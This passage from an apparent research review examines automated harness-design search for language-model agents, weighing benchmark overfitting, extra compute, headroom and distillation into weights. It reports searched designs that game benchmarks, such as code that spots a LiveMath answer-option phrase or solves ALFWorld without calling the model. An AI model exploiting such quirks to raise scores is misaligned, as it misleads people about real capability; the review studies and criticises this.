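Meta-Harness, for example, found a design for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, that solved 13 more of 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 27.1 points. One rule in the design warned the model about large patches, with limits of 12 added lines and 8 deleted lines that the proposer had inferred from successful and failed runs on the search set. Disabling that rule lost 3 tasks, so O is 3/13, or 23%. The design also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the plain harness. The plain harness solved 3 more tasks when given three attempts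 per task instead of two, so T is also 23%. The other 7 tasks, or 54%, are G. The remaining edits included a message telling the model when a command had not changed any file, which would be useful in any code repository.

The patch-size rule shows why the method needs judgement. The rule might help outside the benchmark, where short fixes are also common, but it could also push a model to shorten a correct patch that needs fifty lines. Ding and colleagues count it as overfitting because its limits came from the benchmark's own tasks.

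#### The totals

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and executor, covering Meta-Harness, Lin and colleagues' method, and SkillOpt, which edits only an instruction document. Twenty-one combinations showed a significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and test-time scaling 14%, which leaves about 32% that might generalise.

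These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Grouping the 21 results by benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting (O) | Test-time scaling (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied connections) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
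| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, which both have strong regularities to exploit. A study with more software benchmarks would have reported much less overfitting. The 54% is therefore weak evidence about design search in general, but the figures for each benchmark show how much the task matters.

On ALFWorld, the design for the smallest executor, Qwen3.5-0.8B, grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every game in the search set without calling the model. The code lists where 47 kinds of object tend to be (e.g. tomatoes on countertops) and contains fixed steps, such as taking an object to the fridge if the task says to cool it. The score therefore measures the program Claude Opus 4.8 wrote as proposer, not the executor's ability.

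That program also solved 93.3% of held-out games, which included kinds of task and a type of room that the search never saw. Opus 4.8 probably already knew the rules of this well-known game. The program is not overfitted in the usual sense, since it works on unseen games, but it recognises tasks by matching fixed phrases, so it might fail if the wording changed slightly.

In 21 of the 35 LiveMath search questions, one answer option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. The option that says this is always the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the phrase and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default choice in its instructions, and the method by Lin and colleagues added a rule to the prompt.

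The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is again always right, so a held-out test from the same benchmark doesn't reveal that a design relies on this quirk. With its Meta-Harness design, Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly but only 31% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, by far the strongest executor in the study, gained 48.6 points on the search questions, and Ding and colleagues attribute all of that gain to the quirk. Its large gain is therefore not evidence that design search keeps its value for strong models.

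On CREATE, the score rises with the number of good and varied answers. Meta-Harness produced a design for Claude Haiku 4.5 that makes 20 model calls per question, and running the plain harness more often recovered 49% of that design's gain. For Qwen3.6-35B, the plain harness scored higher than the searched design when given the same compute.

#### Limits of the remainder

G is an upper limit on real improvement. The audit may miss shortcuts, especially ones spread through a design, and any it misses count towards G. The winning candidate's luck also counts towards G, because no step in the procedure removes it. This probably explains why two SWE-bench designs with a G of 100% did worse than the plain harness on 50 new tasks.

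Outside ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on search tasks in 13 of 15 cases, less than half as large in 8, and negative in 4. Ding and colleagues tried the standard remedy on Meta-Harness, choosing the final design by its score on a separate validation set. This raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but only 0.8 on LiveMath, and it made 6 of the 16 designs worse. Validation can filter out designs that scored well on the search tasks by luck, but not designs that fit a quirk shared by the search and validation tasks.

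For some tasks, T's compute-matched baseline counts as successful if any attempt succeeds, as in the Qwen3-4B example. This gives the baseline the same oracle that parallel sampling had on Terminal-Bench, and makes extra attempts look more useful than they would be in practice.

### Smaller gains for stronger executors

The study by Ding and colleagues also includes searches repeated for models of different sizes. These are the gains in points on the search set with Meta-Harness:

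| Executor | ALFWorld | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.0 | 20.0 |

The largest model gained least on both benchmarks. On ALFWorld, all five designs reached 100%, so it gained least only because it had failed the fewest games with the plain harness. Most of these gains also come from quirks. The table is therefore weak evidence that better models can do on their own what useful harnesses do.

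SWE-bench is more informative because its remainder is larger. Two older general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, gained 27.1 and 33.3 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is tuned for programming, gained 12.5, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.3. The two older models also improved on the held-out tasks, but Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3.6-27B scored lower on them than before.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing on the SWE-bench search tasks. Ding and colleagues ran it only with the method by Lin and colleagues, so they did not test whether Meta-Harness would have improved its results. Opus 4.8 also had little room to improve. In another study it solved 82% of SWE-bench Verified in a plain harness, and Ding and colleagues had removed tasks that take over an hour to fix. The result is consistent with the view that a strong model needs no help with these issues, but it is weak evidence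 for anything else because the model nearly solves the benchmark.

### Searches designed to generalise

If benchmark fitting is a fault of particular search methods, better methods could avoid it. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows regularisation from machine learning, where a penalty on complexity stops a model from memorising its training data. The proposer may combine several edits in one candidate early in the search but progressively fewer later, which makes it clearer which edit changed the score. The search also gives the proposer a record of ideas that have already failed. Before any candidate runs, a critic model rejects edits that mention task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.

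The rules for accepting a candidate are stricter than usual as well. Xia, Han and colleagues first run the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varies by chance. A candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than this margin. If its gain ΔS over the current harness exceeds the margin, its relative increase in token use ΔC must satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where β₀ and β₁ are fixed numbers. A larger gain can thus justify a larger cost. Components that bring no measurable gain for several rounds become targets for deletion.

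In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 was both proposer and executor. Each method searched for designs using 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. Xia, Han and colleagues then tested the designs on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The last column shows the average across those three benchmarks.

| Method | Search tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks |
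|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Method by Lin and colleagues | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five search methods gained about two points on new tasks from the same benchmark, so those results don't show which method is better. On other benchmarks, the four older methods ranged from a 1.7-point loss to a 0.9-point gain, while RRSI gained 3.9 points. RRSI had the smallest gain on the tasks used during the search. When Xia, Han and colleagues removed all of its restrictions, the score on those tasks rose to 92.8, but the average on other benchmarks fell to 40.3.

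Part of RRSI's gain still comes from extra compute, as Xia, Han and colleagues acknowledge. Its design used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, against 1.56 million for the plain harness and 3.80 million for the search without restrictions. No baseline uses the extra 0.86 million tokens for more sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 3.9-point gain could have come from a vote or a second attempt.

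A second experiment is more relevant to stronger models. Xia, Han and colleagues ran separate searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, then tested each design on SWE-bench Verified, which the searches had not used.

| Executor | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Share of errors removed | Gain on SWE-bench | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.1 | 40% | 2.2 | 9% |
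| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 | 23% | 1.8 | 10% |

On the search tasks, the search helped the stronger model much less than the weaker one, even after allowing for headroom. On the new benchmark, it removed about the same share of errors for both. This may be because the weaker model's extra gain on Terminal-Bench was mostly benchmark fitting. Two models from different developers are too few to establish that, but the pattern is a reason to measure trends in uplift on tasks outside the search benchmark.

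#### Fewer spoiled successes

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, work out how the balance between repaired failures and spoiled successes depends on the strength of the executor. Let p be the share of tasks solved in the plain harness, r the share of failures that a new design repairs, and q the share of successes that it spoils. The gain is

(1 − p)r − pq

and it is positive only if

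q < r(1 − p)/p

A design helps a model that solves half its tasks if r is larger than q. If the model solves 90% of its tasks (p = 0.9), r must be more than nine times q. A design that occasionally makes the model fail tasks it would otherwise solve can therefore help a weak executor and harm a strong one, even if it repairs the same share of failures for both. This fits the held-out losses that Ding and colleagues found, none of which involved executors of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

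TransHarness tries to keep q low by intervening only at particular moments. A proposer compares a successful and a failed run of the same task to find the decision that made the difference, then writes a trigger and a piece of guidance. For example, when an agent's own tests pass, the harness may prompt it to check whether they cover every requirement. The guidance tells the agent what to check but not what to change. An early version of one rule told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, because the first version could have led to needless edits.

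The program then replays each trigger on old runs of other tasks. It drops rules that fire on almost every run, or more often on successful runs than on failed ones. A separate model rejects rules whose guidance depends on the solution to the original task.

For the comparison with other methods, Xia, Wang and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro as the source and tested on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 software tasks from different repositories. The executor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-swe-agent, ran each task three times. Recovered and spoiled runs are given as percentages of all runs.

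| Design | Score | Recovered | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 73.2 | – | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 73.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness's design gained 2.0 points on the source tasks but lost more than that on the new benchmark. The methods solved similar numbers of previously failed tasks and differed mainly in how many previously solved tasks they failed. Both counts include ordinary variation, because two runs of an unchanged harness would also produce different results on some tasks.

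The comparison by Xia, Wang and colleagues is a weak test of the rival methods. They let Meta-Harness try only one candidate, while a typical search tries about 60. RRSI tested four candidates on ten tasks each, and none passed RRSI's acceptance rule. A team following that rule would have kept the plain harness, but the comparison used the best of the rejected candidates.

The gain for TransHarness is also uncertain. It was 11 more successes in 339 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8 points, and the three rounds of testing gave gains of 6.2, 3.5 and 0.0 points. The stronger evidence is that TransHarness improved all twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark that Xia, Wang and colleagues tried, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The combinations share tasks, so the results are not independent, but a method with no effect would be unlikely to improve all twelve.

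The number of source tasks seems to matter a lot. Designs built from 25 and 50 source tasks lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points, while using 75 raised it by 1.2. The smaller searches also used somewhat different selection rules, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause. Many of the searches whose designs transferred poorly used fewer than 50 tasks, including the one by Wang and colleagues on Terminal-Bench.

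#### A search for lower cost

Extra compute cannot explain the results of *SoL-Pi*, because it searched for ways to use fewer tokens while allowing only small losses in ability. Xia, Han and colleagues reduced benchmark fitting by restricting the search. *SoL-Pi* instead used 535 varied environments, most of them built from real GitHub issues, and never gave the proposer results from its test benchmark, EdgeBench.

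The resulting design kept four changes. One lets the agent edit a file and run a test in a single step. Another replaces a long tool output with a short excerpt after the model has processed it twice, and keeps the full text available on request. The third compresses build logs, and the fourth shortens the conversation at cheaper moments. With GPT-5.6 Sol on EdgeBench, the design used 49% fewer tokens and cost a third less than Pi, the coding harness it started from, but it scored 42.0 compared with Pi's 44.8.

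With Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the search, the design used 45% fewer tokens and kept 94% of the score. Savings like this may last longer than fixes for a model's mistakes, since users still pay for every token a stronger model reads. *SoL-Pi* also lists a version that uses only one of the four changes and scores 47.2, which is 2.4 points higher than Pi. But that version was the best of several on EdgeBench itself, so its lead may be partly luck.

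## Does the harness matter less as models improve?

If a strong model does equally well in every reasonable harness, even a careful design search will find nothing useful. Comparisons of hand-written harnesses and commercial coding agents also show how much a model's score depends on the software around it, and some of these comparisons use stronger models than the search experiments do.

The headroom hypothesis holds that uplift falls as the plain-harness score rises. Part of this is arithmetic, because a harness that removes a constant share ρ of errors adds fewer points when there is less headroom. Harder tasks would restore the uplift if only the headroom had shrunk. It would be more serious for design search if ρ also fell as models improved, because more of the stronger model's failures would be ones that a harness can't fix, and harder tasks would restore less of the uplift.

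### Two models on the same questions

The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which five models (the proposers) wrote harnesses for two executors, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. An answer might depend on whether a character saw that something had changed. Each proposer wrote three harnesses per executor and could test and revise them on 195 questions with known answers. Qian and colleagues then tested all the harnesses on 3,900 questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

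| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, plain | GPT-5.4-mini, harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | Gemini 3.5 Flash, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50 | 89 | 49 | 92 |
| Hi-ToM | 57 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| MMToM-QA | 41 | 70 | 75 | 84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47 | 71 | 98 | 96 |
| Average | 48.8 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 87.1 |

The weaker model gained 26.2 points and the stronger one 11.0. Across all the runs, uplift and headroom correlated at 0.75, which Qian and colleagues call a "headroom law". That name is too strong, because both quantities are calculated from the plain score, which creates some correlation by itself, and the data contain only eight combinations of model and benchmark.

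Overall, the harnesses removed about half of each model's errors (51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini). This resembles the earlier Qwen-to-Gemini result, where most of the loss in points came from reduced headroom. But here the similarity between the two models depends on BigToM. On the other three benchmarks, the harnesses removed 44% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors but only about 5% of Gemini's. On BigToM, both models started at about 50%, which is no better than guessing because each question has two options. Many of the harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini answered most BigToM questions with ordinary code, without calling the model.

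Results on those three benchmarks therefore suggest that ρ falls too. The harnesses also lowered Gemini's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of proposer and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. Qian and colleagues suggest that extra prompts and rules disrupt a model that already answers well.

The hand-designed UserHarness, however, raised GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9% and Gemini to 94.1% by reconstructing what each person in a story saw, believed and intended. To average 94.1%, it must have removed nearly half of Gemini's errors on the other three benchmarks, even if it answered every BigToM question correctly. Gemini's remaining errors were therefore often fixable, but the automatically written harnesses usually failed to fix them. The best of those harnesses did much better than the average one, raising Gemini to 93.9% by correcting 772 answers while making 63 correct answers wrong. It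 was the best of 15 on the test questions, though, so its score may partly reflect luck.

Commercial coding agents provide weaker support for the hypothesis. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's default harnesses. One of METR's harnesses is a plain ReAct loop, and another, Triframe, adds an adviser before each action.

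If heavily engineered products can't beat simple harnesses, an automated search may struggle to do so too. But the comparison doesn't show that harnesses matter less than they used to, because METR's earlier tests had also found that the two products were probably no better. METR's harnesses are also a more demanding baseline than a bare loop, because METR developed them for this kind of measurement.

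### Large differences between harnesses

Other comparisons show that harness choice matters a great deal. The widest data come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, who ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering programming, web use, science and customer service. They recorded accuracy and cost. On some benchmarks, they tested each model in a specialist harness, made for that benchmark, and a generalist one.

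Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of the leaderboard with 18 models. They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which a gain from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. This partly corrects for models having less room to improve at high accuracy. They then predicted the scores from the benchmark and the price of a run, and found that adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare to two years of falling prices.

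Whether a harness helped also depended on the model. On GAIA, switching to the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others. But on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, a harness that debugs its own programs made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

The analysis neither supports nor refutes the headroom hypothesis. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to show whether harnesses are becoming more or less important. They expect harnesses to stay important or become more so, and consider it less likely that more powerful models will no longer need advanced ones. Nearly all their comparisons use one generalist harness as the baseline, so a weakness in that harness would make the others look better. Some specialist harnesses may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues had to drop one from their results because of leaked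 data.

#### Easy and hard questions on GAIA

Before running the experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness. The study tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three planned attempts at each. One harness was a ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without access to tools, then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

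The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness. A fault in Anthropic's service stopped many Claude runs. The first two columns leave those runs out, and the last column counts them as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, stopped runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
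| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The gap shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted, but not on the harder ones. On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The paper describes sensitivity as growing within the Claude family on these questions, but gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points are better described as flat. The service fault occurred when the agent fetched web pages, so leaving out the stopped runs may also have removed some harder attempts and widened Opus's gap.

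Extra compute probably doesn't explain the gains. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 for the other two harnesses, and it also produced more text. The harness that plans first was Gemini's most accurate on Level 2 and its cheapest per correct answer.

The experiment's setup limits what it shows about design search. ReAct had a web browser instead of the other harnesses' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Some of Opus's 28 points may therefore come from tools rather than planning, especially as the two planning harnesses had similar estimated effects for Opus. Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to control costs. A separate planning step may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps between harnesses could be smaller with reasoning on.

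The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses also includes any harm the worst one does. Haiku's large gap on Level 1 came mostly from the plan-first harness, with which it solved only 22.6% of the questions. A model with a gap like this is sensitive to its harness but may gain little from a better one.

### Procedures that the model could have written itself

As models get better at programming, they may build their own tools and procedures during a task. A developer's harness would then add little, even on hard tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this idea on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive visual games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score rewards completing levels in few actions, relative to a human baseline.

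The general harness gave the coding agent Codex a description of how to interact with the game and a workspace, and let it organise its notes as it liked. The specialised harness sorted the observations by level and attempt, required a written account of how the game works, and used a script to restart the game after a loss. The agent could have done all of this in the general harness, and the specialised harness contained no extra facts about any game.

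Rodionov ran both harnesses on the 25 public games with two models, each at two reasoning settings. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last two columns show how much of the gap to a perfect score the specialised harness closed, and its cost as a multiple of the general harness's.

| Executor | General | Specialised | Lead | Share of gap closed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
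| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 35% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% | 1.7 |

The lead fell from 25.6 points to 8.3, as the headroom hypothesis predicts. The strongest configuration had less left to gain, but the harness closed more than twice as large a share of that gap. The harness also went from costing nearly seven times as much to less than twice as much.

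The specialised harness still used more tokens in every configuration, and Rodionov did not give the general harness the same budget, so some of the lead may come from extra reasoning. Token use is hard to compare, though, because an agent that reaches more levels also uses tokens to play them. Rodionov also developed the specialised harness in earlier work on the same benchmark, so its procedures may suit these games unusually well.

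A model can fail to apply information it has been given, as one component shows. The general harness's description already included instructions to restart after losing and avoid restarting at other times. Moving that decision into a script still raised the score, by 11.1 points with GPT-5.5 at its high setting and 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at max. Sol apparently needed the script less, which suggests that the model had partly taken over the script's function.

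Another experiment changed one instruction in the general harness, so that the agent was instructed to stop and report when unsure. A script then sent the agent a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue, but no advice about the game. This change raised the ARC-AGI-3 score in all four configurations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of text-based labyrinths that played no part in choosing the instruction. On Terminal-Bench the effects were small and mixed.

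A stronger model may also make better use of what a harness supplies. Rodionov had agents complete seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.4 to 8.5 points but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's in three of four comparisons, by up to 2.4 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that stronger models don't always get less from their harness.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

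GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in any of these comparisons, shows one of the largest differences between harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, on a set of games that is not fully public. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between calls to the model, which they make repeatedly during a game. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). When the conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which shortens earlier material so that the model can continue to use it.

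Without the earlier reasoning, the model has to reconstruct its theory of the game from its notes. If the notes don't record why it ruled out an idea, it may test that idea again. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand. That approach depends on keeping the rules from one move to the next.

Retaining more context also made runs more efficient. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, 34 points above its score using the Standard harness at maximum effort, so extra reasoning at each step did not make up for the lost context.

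An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes, retained reasoning and compaction, with that model. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had an interest in a higher score.

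Astra's 37-point gap is strong evidence that a harness can limit a very capable model, but weaker evidence that harness design adds something new. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, which makes it suitable for comparing them, but it withholds a feature that OpenAI's own service offers, and the gap is partly due to that missing feature. TNW also points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Much of the apparent leap between the models was therefore due to the different harnesses.

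A design search did not find these changes either. The hidden reasoning is available only through the provider's service, so a search that edited only notes and prompts could at best have approximated it. Once the provider turns such a feature on by default, it becomes part of the plain harness, and a search has nothing left to add. A score of 99.9% on these games also leaves almost no room for improvement.

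### Harnesses written during a game

Memory and tools help on unfamiliar games, so an automated method has improvements to find there. Wang and colleagues found no gain on new tasks from their searches on Terminal-Bench, but they got much better results when they let an agent change its own harness while it played games.

The experiment started with VISTA, a hand-designed harness for visual games, with the part that lets its memory develop switched off. In the control condition, the agent played in this fixed harness and used feedback from the game to revise its approach. In a second condition, it could also rewrite its memory. In a third, it could rewrite its memory, tools, written skills and hooks (code that runs automatically at certain moments). Each run allowed up to 2,000 actions in one game. The table shows average scores over the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

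| Executor | Fixed harness | Agent rewrites memory | Agent rewrites the full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Terra in the fixed harness and also gained more, 34.2 points against 17.1. It closed 60% of its gap to a perfect score, while Terra closed 22%. The headroom hypothesis predicts that the model with the lower starting score gains more. Opus likely gained more because each model wrote its own harness changes, and the stronger model was better at designing harnesses as well as playing.

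The agents wrote tools for the particular game they were playing. One tool compared successive frames to show what had changed, another recorded which game states led to which others, and a third marked routes. In one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 with the full set of changes, but was only 1.5 with memory rewriting alone. Free editing raised Opus's score in 19 of the 25 games and lowered it in 4.

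Each of these harnesses developed during a single game, rather than as a reusable design, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on another. The experiment shows that searching can be worth the effort, but it does not test whether a frozen harness transfers. Unlike an ordinary design search, this search has to be repeated for every game.

The comparison with plain extra effort is fairly good because both conditions had the same number of actions, but the action count leaves out the tokens used to write and run tools. A second experiment used five long strategy and adventure games from EdgeBench, including NetHack. It limited each run to 12 hours, which should include most of the time spent rewriting the harness. The starting harnesses were Claude Code and Codex, and the program decided whether to change the harness after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first.

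The gains were smaller. Averaged over two runs, Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. Opus improved in four of the five games and GPT-5.4 in three. Most changes were to memory, such as ones that diagnosed a failure or got the agent out of a repeated loop. The starting harnesses were more complete than the fixed version of VISTA, so they may already have included the most useful tools.

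Wang and colleagues give three reasons why games suit this kind of search: models still fail at them often, models can't rely on familiar procedures, and games give detailed feedback. A failed software test may show only that the patch is wrong, while a game shows the effect of each move. A proposer can therefore learn more from one attempt at a game, which matters when it has only one task to learn from.

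They also chose models that could make progress on ARC-AGI-3 without nearly solving it, which favours harness search because it leaves room for improvement. Stronger models have already removed that room on these games. Wang and colleagues note that VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5, using only the version that rewrites its memory, so letting that model write tools as well could not raise its score.

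### Does the value disappear or move?

On a fixed set of tasks, the value of a better harness eventually disappears. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 98% on MuMA-ToM in the plain harness, and the added harnesses mostly gave it more chances to make mistakes. A team that works on tasks like these can expect design search to stop being useful once a new model handles them well, except perhaps for cutting costs.

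The evidence mostly favours the view that the harness's value moves to harder tasks as models improve. The choice of harness barely affected Claude Opus 4.7's score on GAIA's easier questions, but changed it by 14 to 28 points on the harder ones. If ρ fell steadily as models improved, Opus should have been less sensitive to the harness than Haiku on both levels. A specialised harness also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a larger share of its possible improvement than it gave GPT-5.5. The main counterexample is Gemini on the theory-of-mind tests, though a hand-designed harness recovered much of what the automatically written ones had missed there.

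Search does not help on every hard task. On Terminal-Bench, a core of difficult tasks stayed unsolved whatever the search changed, perhaps because the models lacked the necessary ability. The harness helps most on tasks where the model can do the individual steps but loses track of information, lacks a suitable tool or applies a known procedure unreliably. The four games in which Opus 4.8 went from below 15 points in the fixed harness to a perfect score with its own changes are likely examples. These tasks will differ with each generation of models, so a team would need to keep finding new tasks as well as new designs.

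None of these studies cleanly separates the strength of the model from the difficulty of the tasks. A better test would give each model a set of tasks that it solves about half the time in a plain harness, then run a search with the same budget for each. The models would then have equal room to improve, so a smaller gain for the newer ones would show that ρ is falling. BigToM happens to come close to this test, since GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash both started near 50% and gained about 40 points. But code that answers without calling the model can produce equal gains for any two models, so the test would need tasks that the executor has to solve itself.

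## Can training put a searched design into the model?

Comparing an older model with a newer one can show that a harness component has stopped helping, but not why, because the two models differ in many ways. Several experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by training a single model on runs that it or a stronger model produced with a harness, then removing the harness and measuring how much of the gain remains.

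### From recorded runs to new weights

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The model M works on training tasks inside the searched design h1. The program records each run, or trajectory, which includes everything the model read, wrote and did.
2. The program keeps the runs that scored well.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the recorded outputs when it sees the same inputs. Many of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.
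4. The researchers put the trained model, M′, back in the starting harness h0 and test it on held-out tasks.

The trained model no longer needs the design to match its old score if S(h0, M′) is as high as S(h1, M). But adding the design back may still raise the trained model's score, so the design is redundant only if its uplift for that model, U(h1, M′), is also close to zero.

Recorded runs can also refer to instructions that the model won't have later. *EvoIn* (2026) deals with this by having an agent rewrite the runs so that decisions prompted by the harness read as the model's own reasoning.

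### A travel-planning experiment with two small models

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, open-weight models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each task is to write a travel plan covering several days, which a program scores. A proposer, Kimi K3, used 48 tasks to improve the harness over 13 rounds for the 4B model and 5 for the 9B model. For the 4B model, the search added three tools and a file of lessons, among other changes. For the 9B model, it added only a file of lessons.

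The training data consisted of 82 good runs for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B model, all from the same 48 tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 on 72 other tasks.

| Model | Starting harness | Searched design | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original weights | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.3 |
| 4B, trained | 29.0 | 37.9 | 8.9 |
| 9B, original weights | 32.3 | 44.2 | 11.9 |
| 9B, trained | 45.4 | 44.9 | −0.5 |

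In the starting harness, each trained model did about as well as the original model had done in the searched design. Restoring the searched design made no measurable difference for the trained 9B model, but the trained 4B model still gained 8.9 points from it. Tian and colleagues treat most differences below 3.5 points as noise.

However, neither model learned to work without a harness. The starting harness already had a ledger of collected facts, a checkpoint partway through the task, a check before submission, and rules that block certain actions. With the original 9B weights, removing the ledger and the parts that depend on it lowered the score on the held-out tasks by 14.5 points. Tian and colleagues did not test the trained models without these parts.

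The failures suggest that training did more than copy the design. The original 4B model often repeated a call or ran out of steps, and delivered a plan on 55% of the held-out tasks. Training raised this to 78%, while the searched design had raised it to 90%. The original 9B model nearly always delivered a plan, but 28% of its runs failed because the plan was poor. Training cut that share to 5%. On the 48 search tasks, the search had barely changed how often runs failed this way.

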